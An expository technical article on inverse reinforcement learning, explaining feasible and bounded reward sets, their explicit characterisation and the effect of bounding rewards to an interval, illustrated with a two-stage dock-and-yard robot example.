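# Feasible reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning with bounded rewards

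## What does it mean for a reward function to explain behaviour, and why restrict its size?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an expert, a person or program that already does the task well, and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

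*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for learning an expert's reward function instead of only copying the expert's behaviour. A reward function helps people interpret the expert's decisions, and it can train an agent for the same task in a different environment, where copied behaviour may be useless. However, infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour. Much of the recent theory therefore describes all of them at once, usually requiring every reward to lie in a fixed interval such as $[-1,1]$.

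### A robot with two decisions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Without its reward function, it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of decisions), and transition probabilities $p_h(s'|s,a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the same setup, and the definitions below follow that paper except for one change of sign.

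Suppose a robot can be in a dock or in a yard, and can either stay or go. "Stay" always leaves it where it is. "Go" moves it to the other place with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The horizon is 2, so the robot acts twice. A policy gives the probability $\pi_h(a|s)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. The expert policy is to stay when in the dock and go when in the yard, at both stages.

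Now attach a reward of 1 for staying in the dock and 0 for everything else. The value $V_h(s)$ is the expected total reward from stage $h$ to the end when the robot follows the expert policy from state $s$. $Q_h(s,a)$ is the same total when the robot first takes action $a$, whatever the expert would have done, and follows the expert from then on. The action gap $A_h(s,a)$ is the difference, the amount lost by that one departure:

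$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a|s)\,Q_h(s,a),\qquad A_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-Q_h(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}=0$, since nothing follows the last stage. The calculation runs backwards from stage 2.

| Stage | State | Action | Reward | Q | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dock | stay (expert) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | dock | go | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | yard | go (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
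| 2 | yard | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | dock | stay (expert) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | dock | go | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | yard | go (expert) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | yard | stay | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For instance, going from the yard at stage 1 earns no immediate reward but gives a 0.8 chance of being in the dock at stage 2, where the expert receives a reward of 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when none of its gaps is negative. A negative gap would mean that a single departure from the policy pays. Conversely, if no single departure pays at any stage, then none pays at the last stage, so none pays at the last two together, and so on back to the first. The expert policy passes this test. In the yard at stage 2 both actions have a gap of zero, which is allowed: the expert need not be the only optimal policy. (Most papers, including those of Metelli and his co-authors, use the advantage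 $Q-V$, which is the gap with its sign reversed.)

A reward function is feasible for a given process and expert policy if the expert policy is optimal under it. The feasible set contains all feasible rewards, and the bounded feasible set contains those whose values all lie in the chosen interval. "Optimal" here means optimal in every state at every stage, including states that the expert never reaches. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) relaxes this and requires only that the expert do as well as possible from the starting state. The two definitions disagree if, for example, the robot starts in the dock and the reward above is changed to give an extra 1 for staying in the yard at stage 2. The new reward meets the relaxed definition because the expert still gets a total of 2 from the dock, the most possible in two steps. It fails the stricter one because a robot in the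 yard at stage 2 should stay, but the expert policy is to go.

### Many rewards for one policy

The simplest feasible reward is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a total reward of zero, so they are all optimal, including the expert's. The same is true of any constant reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rightly call the zero solution degenerate and of no practical use, but the definition of feasibility does not exclude it.

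A more interesting alternative gives the robot a reward of −1 for each stage it spends in the yard and 0 for each stage in the dock. All gaps at stage 2 are then zero, and at stage 1 the wrong action lowers the expected return by 0.8 in either state. The expert policy is still optimal, but this reward function penalises being in the yard instead of rewarding being in the dock. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a term from statistics for this situation, saying that the data only "partially identify" the reward. If two reward functions lead to identical expert behaviour, more demonstrations of that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

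According to Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the application at hand. Either reward works for reproducing the robot's behaviour in the original yard, but in a changed environment the two may favour different actions. Suppose the dock door jams, so that "go" leaves the robot in the dock, and a faulty brake lets it roll into the yard nine times in ten when it chooses "stay". Under the reward for choosing "stay" in the dock, "stay" is still the better first action there, worth 1.1 against 1 for "go". Under the penalty for being in the yard, "go" is better, worth 0 against −0.9 for "stay".

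The traditional response is to pick one reward by some further criterion, such as the largest margin between the expert's actions and the alternatives, or the greatest entropy (randomness) in the resulting behaviour. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed studying the whole feasible set instead, to find out how errors in the estimated transitions and the estimated expert policy carry over to the recovered reward. The set depends only on the process and the expert, whereas a single selected reward also depends on the selection rule, so each algorithm would need its own analysis. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also studied the feasible set, for finite horizons, because they were designing a way to gather data and wanted the data to be useful to any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm run afterwards.

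For Lazzati and colleagues, the members of the set are equally plausible candidates for the expert's true reward, but only when the sole evidence is that the expert acts optimally. The set includes the zero reward, for example, although nobody seriously believes that a skilled driver is indifferent to everything. Demonstrations in several environments or from several experts can narrow down the candidates, as can other human feedback, but such evidence is not always available. The set-based approach postpones the choice of a reward.

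### Why rewards need a limit

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number $c$ also multiplies $V$, $Q$ and $A$ by $c$. No gap changes sign, so the optimal policies stay the same. The expert's behaviour therefore doesn't reveal the overall size of the rewards, which leaves errors without a natural scale. Suppose an analyst estimates the success rate of "go" as 0.7 when it is actually 0.8. The resulting error in $Q_1(\text{yard},\text{go})$ is 0.1 with the original reward, but 100 with a reward 1,000 times as large, which explains the behaviour equally well.

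Theorems about sample size have to account for the scale of the rewards. The error theorem that Metelli and colleagues proved in 2021 assumes a cap $R_{\max}$ on the rewards, which they use to bound the value function. Lindner and colleagues let rewards range over $[0,R_{\max}]$, and the number of samples in their bound for uniform sampling grows as $R_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Their bound therefore depends on $\varepsilon$ only as a fraction of $R_{\max}$.

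A cap also appears in an early algorithm for the inverse problem, the linear program of Ng and Russell, which selects a single reward. Komanduru and Honorio restate it for a process that never ends, with a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that shrinks later rewards and a reward $R$ that depends only on the state. The expert plays action $a_1$ everywhere, and $P_a(i)$ is the row of transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $i$. The program is

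$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i\min_{a\neq a_1}F_{ai}^{\top}R-\lambda\|R\|_1\qquad\text{subject to}\quad F_{ai}^{\top}R\ge 0,\quad \|R\|_\infty\le R_{\max},$$

where $F_{ai}$ is the row $P_{a_1}(i)$ minus the row $P_a(i)$, multiplied on the right by the inverse of the matrix $I-\gamma P_{a_1}$. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The matrix inverse turns rewards into values, so $F_{ai}^{\top}R$ is how much better the expected next state is after $a_1$ than after $a$, which is the action gap divided by $\gamma$. The first constraint is feasibility. The objective adds up, over states, the gap of the closest rival action, and subtracts a penalty on the sum of absolute rewards, with weight $\lambda$, to favour simple reward functions.

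Without the last constraint, which caps the reward's size at $R_{\max}$, the program may have no maximum. Doubling $R$ doubles the whole objective, including the penalty, so if any feasible reward scores above zero, scaling it up raises the score without limit. If none does, the zero reward is already optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the cap as the remedy for this unboundedness. With the cap, any optimal reward that scores above zero must reach it, since otherwise scaling the reward up would raise the score. The size of the solution therefore depends on the chosen $R_{\max}$ and gives no information about the expert. Komanduru and Honorio's method instead sets the scale with a lower bound. It requires every $F_{ai}^{\top}R$ to be at least 1, which also rules out the zero reward, and then finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values.

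Metelli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that restricting rewards to $[-1,1]$ loses no generality. This is true for a single reward function, because dividing any non-zero reward by its largest absolute value makes it fit the interval without changing which policies are optimal.

### Does it matter which interval?

Some papers use $[0,1]$ and others $[-1,1]$. If every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, the choice is a matter of taste. Take a reward $r$ in $[-1,1]$ and set $r'=(r+1)/2$, which lies in $[0,1]$. From stage $h$ onwards there are $H-h+1$ rewards still to come under any policy, so

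$$V'_h=\frac{V_h+(H-h+1)}{2},\qquad Q'_h=\frac{Q_h+(H-h+1)}{2},\qquad A'_h=\frac{A_h}{2}.$$

The added constant cancels in the gap, and $r$ is feasible exactly when $r'$ is. The inverse map is $r=2r'-1$. In the robot example, the reward for staying in the dock remains 1, every reward of 0 becomes 1/2, and the largest gap falls from 1.8 to 0.9. Differences between rewards also halve, so an error of $\varepsilon$ on the wider interval corresponds to $\varepsilon/2$ on the narrower one. More generally, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) includes a short proof that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy.

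The cancellation depends on the number of remaining steps being the same whatever the agent does. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of test environments where that number varies. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. The best plan is to carry on as long as possible if every reward is +1, but to stop at once if every reward is −1, even though the two reward functions differ only by a constant. The conversion to $[0,1]$ fails in the same way, because it turns a reward of −1/2 everywhere, which favours stopping, into +1/4 everywhere, which favours carrying on.

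Many implementations of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy demonstrations, implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) documents. If the learned rewards are all positive, the agent may prolong the episode to collect them and never do the task. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of one such algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning. Two matched the expert when every reward was +1 and did worse than random behaviour when every reward was −1. The third succeeded when the rewards were −1 and failed when they were +1. These results show that the sign of the reward can decide the outcome by itself, but they come from toy environments built to expose a single fault, so they do not measure how often it affects real applications.

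Padding short episodes with a final state in which the agent waits until stage $H$ partly solves this problem. Every episode then has the same length, and the two intervals are interchangeable again as long as the conversion also changes the waiting state's reward from 0 to 1/2. But a common convention, which Skalse and colleagues include in their definition of a terminal state, fixes that reward at 0. The constant then cannot be added everywhere, so $[0,1]$ and $[-1,1]$ are different restrictions. The problem does not arise when the horizon is fixed and this convention is not used.

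### How far apart are two sets of rewards?

In practice the transitions and the expert policy come from data, so an analyst obtains the feasible set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ of an estimated problem in place of the true set $\mathcal R$. Judging the estimate takes a distance between sets, and that in turn takes a distance between two rewards. Metelli and colleagues use the largest difference in any single entry, $d(r,\hat r)=\max_{s,a,h}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|$, and build from it the Hausdorff distance:

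$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

This measure is the largest distance from any member of either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions of a similar criterion to recall, which requires that the estimate miss no true candidate, and precision, which requires that it contain no spurious ones.

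In a problem with one state, one stage and two actions, a reward is a pair $(r(a),r(b))$ with both entries in $[-1,1]$. If the expert plays only $a$, the feasible rewards are those with $r(a)\ge r(b)$. If we wrongly estimate that the expert plays both actions, the estimated feasible rewards are only those with $r(a)=r(b)$.

The second set lies inside the first, so every point in the second set is at distance 0 from the first. The point in the first set farthest from the second is $(1,-1)$. The nearest point to it with equal entries is $(0,0)$, at distance 1, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.

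If rewards were not restricted to $[-1,1]$, the first set would also contain $(c,-c)$ for every positive $c$. This reward is at distance $c$ from the second set, so the Hausdorff distance would be infinite. In general, both unrestricted sets contain every positive multiple of their members, so if a reward in one set is at a positive distance from the other set, its multiples are arbitrarily far from that set. The Hausdorff distance is therefore either zero or infinite, so it cannot measure gradual improvement as data accumulate. With the restriction, the distance is at most 1, because the zero reward belongs to both sets and every reward in $[-1,1]$ is within 1 of it.

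## Which reward functions make the observed policy optimal?

If rewards can be any real numbers, one formula produces every feasible reward and no others. Its inputs are the transitions and the expert policy. Its free parameters are a number for each state at each stage and a non-negative penalty for each action that the expert avoids. The derivation doesn't use the interval $[-1,1]$, so we can impose it afterwards.

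### Testing a single candidate

A reward function is feasible if none of its gaps, computed as in the robot example, is negative or, equivalently, if no action has a positive advantage. Metelli and colleagues call this the implicit form of the feasible set and credit Ng and Russell with introducing it, as a system of linear inequalities for processes that never end.

For the actions that the expert does play, the condition is stricter than it looks. $V_h(s)$ is the average of $Q_h(s,a)$ weighted by the expert's own probabilities, so the gaps, weighted in the same way, average to zero:

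$$\sum_a\pi_h(a|s)\,A_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_a\pi_h(a|s)\,Q_h(s,a)=0.$$

If no gap is negative, this is only possible when every gap with a positive weight is zero. The expert's actions must therefore have a gap of zero, while other actions can have a gap of zero or more. Lindner and colleagues split the condition this way for finite horizons.

For the robot that stays in the dock and goes when in the yard, the test amounts to four inequalities, one for each action that the expert avoids:

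$$\begin{aligned}
r_2(\text{dock},\text{stay})-r_2(\text{dock},\text{go})&\ge 0,\\
r_2(\text{yard},\text{go})-r_2(\text{yard},\text{stay})&\ge 0,\\
r_1(\text{dock},\text{stay})-r_1(\text{dock},\text{go})+0.8\,[r_2(\text{dock},\text{stay})-r_2(\text{yard},\text{go})]&\ge 0,\\
r_1(\text{yard},\text{go})-r_1(\text{yard},\text{stay})+0.8\,[r_2(\text{dock},\text{stay})-r_2(\text{yard},\text{go})]&\ge 0.
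\end{aligned}$$

The term in square brackets is how much more the expert earns at stage 2 in the dock than in the yard, and 0.8 is how much the expert's first action raises the chance of being in the dock at that stage. All four inequalities are linear in the rewards because they compare actions followed by the expert's fixed policy, whose value is a weighted sum of rewards.

A computer can easily check such a list of inequalities or search it for a solution. But it is hard to see from the list what the solutions have in common, and with a longer horizon, each inequality at an early stage involves rewards from every later stage.

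### A formula for all of them

The explicit form turns the test around. Instead of starting from a reward and computing values and gaps, it starts from values and gaps and computes the reward. A reward function $r$ is feasible if and only if there are numbers $V_h(s)$ of any sign and numbers $A_h(s,a)\ge 0$ such that, for every stage, state and action,

$$r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

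The indicator $\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}$ equals 1 if the expert never plays $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$, and 0 otherwise. At this point $V$ and $A$ are freely chosen numbers. Part of the proof is to show that they are the expert's values and gaps under the resulting reward.

Start with a feasible reward, and let $V$ and $A$ be the expert's actual values and gaps. At the last stage $Q_H=r_H$, so $r_H(s,a)=V_H(s)-A_H(s,a)$, which is the formula with $V_{H+1}=0$. Now step back one stage at a time. Once the values at stage $h+1$ are known, the definition of $Q$ gives

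$$r_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')=V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s').$$

The gaps of the expert's actions are zero, so inserting the indicator changes nothing. The remaining gaps are non-negative because the reward is feasible. Every feasible reward therefore has the required form.

For the converse, pick any $V$ and any $A\ge 0$ and build $r$ from the formula. The first claim is that the expert's value under $r$ is the chosen $V$. This holds trivially after the last stage, where both are zero. Suppose it holds at stage $h+1$. Taking action $a$ at stage $h$ and following the expert afterwards then yields

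$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')=V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}.$$

The penalty applies only to actions the expert takes with probability zero, so averaging over the expert's actions leaves $V_h(s)$. The claim therefore holds at stage $h$ too, and by induction at every stage. The same line shows that the true gap is zero for actions the expert takes and $A_h(s,a)$ for the others.

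None of the expert's gaps is negative, so the expert policy is optimal, by the argument given earlier, and $r$ is feasible.

The preprint by Lindner and colleagues prints this formula with a plus sign before the sum over next states, although the first line of their proof has a minus. Metelli and colleagues, who take the result from them, print the minus. Implementing the formula with the plus sign can produce rewards for which the expert's policy is not optimal. In the robot example, suppose $V_2(\text{dock})=-1$ and every other value and gap is zero. With the plus sign, the reward at stage 1 is −1 for staying in the dock and −0.2 for going, and the reward in the dock at stage 2 is −1 for either action. The total reward is therefore −2 for staying at stage 1, as the expert does, and −0.4 for going.

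The formula first appeared in a version for processes that never end. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this version with the minus sign and with the sum multiplied by the discount factor. They treat the expert's discount factor as unknown and accept a reward if at least one discount factor makes the expert optimal. Their feasible set is thus a union of sets, each given by the formula with one discount factor.

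### A penalty and a refund

In the formula, the term $-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}$ penalizes actions the expert would not take. The rest, $V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$, is a shaping term, which changes when an agent receives reward without changing which behaviour is best.

The shaping term has no effect on preferences. For example, suppose $V_2(\text{dock})=1$ and every other value and gap is zero. At stage 1 the robot's reward is minus its probability of being in the dock next: $-1$ for staying in the dock, $-0.2$ for going from the dock, $-0.8$ for going from the yard and $0$ for staying in the yard. At stage 2 its reward is $1$ if it is in the dock and $0$ otherwise. Its expected total reward is therefore zero whatever it does.

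The same cancellation happens with any $V$. Along a run, the expected deduction of $V_{h+1}$ at one stage matches the addition of $V_{h+1}$ at the next, and only $V_1$ of the starting state $s_1$ survives. For any policy $\pi'$, the expected total reward is therefore

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]=V_1(s_1)-\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H A_h(s_h,a_h)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a_h|s_h)=0\}\Big].$$

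The first term on the right is the same for every policy that starts in $s_1$. The second adds up the penalties that $\pi'$ incurs. Penalties cannot be negative and the expert incurs none, so no policy can incur less than the expert.

Xu and colleagues observe that the penalty depends on the expert policy, while the other term depends on the transitions. A reward made up only of penalties is therefore feasible whatever the transitions are. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give the simplest case, a reward of 0 for every action the expert takes and −1 for every other action. A reward of this form can explain any behaviour in any environment, but it only restates what the expert did.

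Shaping, by contrast, cancels only under the transitions used to build it. Suppose the dock door jams, as in the earlier example, but the brake still works. Under the shaping reward above, going from the dock at stage 1 still loses only 0.2 but now always gains 1, while staying loses 1 and gains 1, so the robot, which was previously indifferent, now prefers to go.

### From values and gaps to a reward, and back

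Suppose we want a reward under which the expert's values are $V_1=1$ at both the dock and the yard, $V_2(\text{dock})=1$ and $V_2(\text{yard})=0.5$. Suppose also that the gap, which is how far an action's value falls below $V$, is 0.1 at stage 1 and 0.5 at stage 2 for going from the dock, and 0.5 at stage 1 and 0 at stage 2 for staying in the yard. The formula then gives all eight rewards, each equal to $V$ minus the gap minus the next value. "Next value" in the table is the expected value of $V_{h+1}$ after the action.

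| Stage | State | Action | V | Gap | Next value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dock | stay (expert) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | dock | go | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yard | go (expert) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yard | stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | dock | stay (expert) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | dock | go | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | yard | go (expert) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | yard | stay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

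A feasible reward function can give the expert's action a smaller immediate reward than another action. In the dock at stage 1, going earns 0.3 immediately and staying earns nothing, but staying is optimal because going lowers the expected value of the next position from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 0.4.

We can use the rewards to recover the columns for $V$ and the gap that we started with. At stage 2 the expert's value is the reward of the expert's own action, 1 in the dock and 0.5 in the yard. Subtracting the rewards of the other actions gives gaps of 0.5 in the dock and 0 in the yard. The stage 2 values determine the "next value" column for stage 1. In the dock, staying is then worth $0+1=1$ and going is worth $0.3+0.6=0.9$, a gap of 0.1. In the yard, going is worth $0.1+0.9=1$ and staying is worth $0+0.5=0.5$, a gap of 0.5.

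The table can also be used to check the identity for other policies. A robot that starts in the dock and chooses "go" at both stages gets 0.3 at stage 1 and 0.5 at stage 2, wherever it ends up after stage 1, for a total of 0.8. Under the identity, the total is 1 minus a penalty of 0.1 at stage 1 and a penalty of 0.5 at stage 2 if the robot failed to leave the dock, which happens with probability 0.2. This also gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

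### How large is the set?

The recovery works for every feasible reward. The second half of the proof showed that any $V$ we put into the formula is the expert's value under the resulting reward, so two different choices of $V$ cannot produce the same reward. Once we know $V$, we can find the gap of each unplayed action by subtraction. Only the entries of $A$ for played actions stay undetermined, and we can set them to zero because the indicator multiplies them by zero anyway.

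This makes it possible to count. Write $|\mathcal S|$ for the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions, and suppose that the expert is deterministic, that is, plays exactly one action in each state at each stage. There are $H|\mathcal S|$ values to choose and $H|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ gaps, one for each unplayed action. Together they number

$$H|\mathcal S|+H|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)=H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|,$$

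which is the number of entries in the reward function. The robot has four values and four gaps for its eight rewards. Observing a deterministic expert therefore never imposes an exact equation on the rewards. All it imposes is that certain combinations of them, the gaps, are not negative.

The formula also shows that the feasible set is a convex cone, meaning that it contains all non-negative multiples and all sums of its members. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number keeps it feasible, as noted earlier, and so does adding another feasible reward. If $r$ comes from the pair $(V,A)$ and $r'$ from $(V',A')$, then $r+r'$ comes from $(V+V',A+A')$, whose gaps are again non-negative. For example, the robot's behaviour fits a reward of 1 for staying in the dock and also a penalty of 1 for each stage in the yard, so it must also fit their sum. At stage 1, the gap for going from the dock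 is 1.8 under the first reward and 0.8 under the second, so it is 2.6 under the sum.

Setting all the gaps to zero leaves the pure shaping rewards, which form a linear subspace of dimension $H|\mathcal S|$. The subspace contains $-r$ whenever it contains $r$, so the cone does not come to a point at zero. By the identity above, the pure shaping rewards are exactly those under which all policies are equally good from every state. Every other feasible reward is a pure shaping reward plus penalties, each of which subtracts some amount from the reward of one unplayed action in one state at one stage. The transitions determine the subspace, and the expert policy determines which actions can be penalized.

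The robot has four decision points (two places at two stages) with two actions each, so it has 16 deterministic policies. Any reward function makes at least one of them optimal, since we can choose a best action at each decision point, working backwards. The policies' 16 cones therefore fill the eight-dimensional space of rewards. They overlap only on their boundaries, where some action ties with the best one. The zero reward lies in all 16 because it makes every action tie. An analyst who observes the expert's policy can tell which cone contains the true reward, but not where in the cone it lies.

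### When the expert plays more than one action

A stochastic expert constrains the reward more than a deterministic one. If the expert sometimes stays in the yard at stage 2 and sometimes goes, both actions must have a gap of zero there, so the inequality $r_2(\text{yard},\text{go})\ge r_2(\text{yard},\text{stay})$ becomes an equation. This reduces the set of feasible rewards from eight dimensions to seven.

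In general, let $N$ be the number of combinations of stage, state and action that the expert plays with positive probability. The free parameters are the $H|\mathcal S|$ values and the gaps of the $H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-N$ unplayed combinations, so the dimension of the feasible set is

$$H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-(N-H|\mathcal S|).$$

Each action the expert plays beyond the first in a given state and stage removes one dimension from the set of feasible rewards. If the expert plays every action in every state and stage, only the $H|\mathcal S|$ dimensions of pure shaping are left, because the expert is then optimal everywhere only if all actions in a given state and stage are equally good.

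The formula depends on the expert only through the indicator, which depends on whether $\pi_h(a|s)$ is zero. The feasible rewards therefore depend only on the policy's support, the set of actions that the expert plays with positive probability. An expert who stays in the yard half the time has the same feasible rewards as one who stays there one time in a thousand. Metelli and colleagues explain that an optimal policy gives positive probability only to optimal actions, so a rare action is as good as a frequent one.

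This follows from the assumption that the expert is optimal. If a driver takes a side street once in a thousand trips, exact optimality implies that the side street is just as good as the usual route, whereas most people would probably conclude that the driver made a mistake or was curious. Assuming optimality therefore makes the inference sensitive to small errors, because a single mistake by the expert turns an inequality into an equation. How often the expert takes each action is informative only under other assumptions, such as that the expert takes better actions more often.

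Whether the expert is deterministic also affects how fully the reward determines the behaviour. If the expert is deterministic and all the gaps of unplayed actions are strictly positive, the expert policy is the only optimal one, because any departure lowers the expected return. Lindner and colleagues include uniqueness in their statement of the implicit condition. With a stochastic expert, positive gaps still rule out the unplayed actions, but any other mixture of the played ones is also optimal. A robot trained on such a reward may therefore not reproduce the expert's action frequencies.

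### What about states that the expert never reaches?

So far the expert has had to be optimal everywhere, even in states that no run reaches. The weaker condition mentioned earlier looks only at the total reward from the start. Lazzati and colleagues analyse it for deterministic experts. If $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ when the first state comes from a given starting distribution, the condition is

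$$J(\pi^E;r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert policy. Any reward that makes the expert optimal everywhere also satisfies this, so the first set lies inside the second. If the expert reaches every state at every stage with positive probability, the two sets are equal.

The earlier example, with an extra reward of 1 for staying in the yard at stage 2, showed that the two conditions differ. Replacing that 1 with a variable $x$ shows how much they can differ. Staying in the dock still earns 1 at each stage, and everything else earns 0. Every run starts in the dock, and the expert earns 2 from there.

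- If $x\le 0$, the expert is optimal everywhere, since going from the yard at stage 2 is at least as good as staying.
- If $0<x\le 2.25$, the expert's choice in the yard at stage 2 is wrong, but the robot still does best to remain in the dock. Leaving gives at most $0.2\cdot 1+0.8x$, which is no more than 2.
- If $x>2.25$, leaving the dock for the yard pays, and the expert is no longer optimal even from the dock.

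With $x=2$, for instance, the reward is in the second set and not in the first.

The case $x=3$ shows that applying the earlier test only in the states the expert visits does not give the weaker condition. At stage 1 in the dock, going to the yard and then following the expert yields 0.2, because the expert leaves the yard and misses the reward for staying. This is less than 2, so the reward passes the shortened test. But a robot that goes to the yard and stays there gets 2.6. The test fails here because it calculates the value of going to the yard using the expert's bad choice there.

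The theorem that Lazzati and colleagues prove avoids the mistake by varying the continuation. A reward satisfies the weaker condition exactly when, in every state and stage that the expert visits, the expert's action is at least as good as any other under every policy $\bar\pi$ that agrees with the expert in the visited states:

$$Q_h^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi_h^E(s))\ge Q_h^{\bar\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{for all such }\bar\pi\text{, all visited }(s,h)\text{ and all }a.$$

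Here $Q_h^{\bar\pi}$ is the total reward for taking the given action and following $\bar\pi$ afterwards. The policies $\bar\pi$ can take any action in the yard, so one of them stays there. The proof uses an equivalent test, which compares actions in the visited states, assuming that the agent behaves optimally after each action.

They also show that the larger set is the union of the stricter sets, one for each policy that matches the expert in the visited states. The robot has two possible actions in the yard at each of two stages, so there are four such deterministic policies, and the larger set is the union of four of the 16 cones. This union is convex, although a union of cones need not be. The total $J(\pi;r)$ of each fixed policy is linear in $r$, so the requirement that no policy have a higher total than the expert's is a list of linear inequalities, as before.

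The explicit form covers the larger set after one change. The formula allows penalties on any action that the expert never plays, and the weaker condition also allows them on the expert's own actions in states that the expert never reaches. The refund argument still proves that the expert is optimal, because whatever $V$ is, every policy gets $V_1$ of the starting state minus its penalties, and the expert never incurs one. Conversely, if the expert is optimal from the starting state, we can take $V$ to be the highest achievable values and the penalties to be the losses relative to them.

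With this extra freedom, the reward no longer determines $V$. If $x=2$, the value chosen for the yard at stage 2 must be at least 2, because staying earns 2 and no action can earn more than the value. It can be at most 2.25, because a higher value would require a negative penalty for going from the dock at stage 1. Any value in this range gives the same reward. Some entries of the reward don't affect the condition. If the robot always starts in the dock, no policy can put it in the yard at stage 1, so the rewards there can take any values, as Lazzati and colleagues note for unreachable states in general.

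Which condition is preferable depends on what the analyst knows about the expert and what the reward is for. The stricter condition requires knowing the expert's choice in every state, but recordings cover only the states the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the stricter condition is also unnecessary if the goal is to train an agent for the same task from the same start, because a well-trained agent will not visit the other states either. They show that if the data miss at least one state at every stage, a reward that is certain to meet the stricter condition, whatever the expert does in the missing states, must give all the expert's actions at a given stage the same reward, with some variation allowed at stage 1, and the other actions no more. Such a reward is the 0 and −1 reward with a constant added at each stage and penalties of varying size.

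The argument for the weaker condition is less convincing if the environment changes. Suppose $x=2$ and a faulty brake lets the robot roll out of the dock. The robot would then often be in the yard at stage 2, where this reward favours staying but the expert would go. Under the stricter condition, the reward would have to make the expert's choice optimal there too. That is useful if somebody can find out what the expert would choose. Metelli and colleagues assume the learner can ask the expert for an action in any state at any stage, and they require the expert's policy to be optimal in every state at every stage.

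## What does the interval do to the set of feasible rewards?

In the explicit form, the values $V$ can be any numbers, and the gaps $A$ need only be nonnegative. Some papers, such as *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024), define the feasible set this way, over all real-valued rewards. Metelli and colleagues instead included the interval $[-1,1]$ in their 2023 definition. Their set is the part of the cone inside the cube of reward functions whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Every reward in the cone still has a scaled copy in this set, but $V$ and $A$ can no longer vary independently.

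### What the interval keeps

Dividing a reward function by its largest absolute entry brings it into the interval without changing which policies are optimal, so the bounded feasible set contains a positive multiple of every feasible reward.

The set is also never empty when the only requirement is that the expert be exactly optimal, because the zero reward always belongs to it. The 0 and −1 reward described earlier also belongs to it, and gives every unplayed action a gap of exactly 1. Adding further requirements, such as a minimum gap, can make the set empty.

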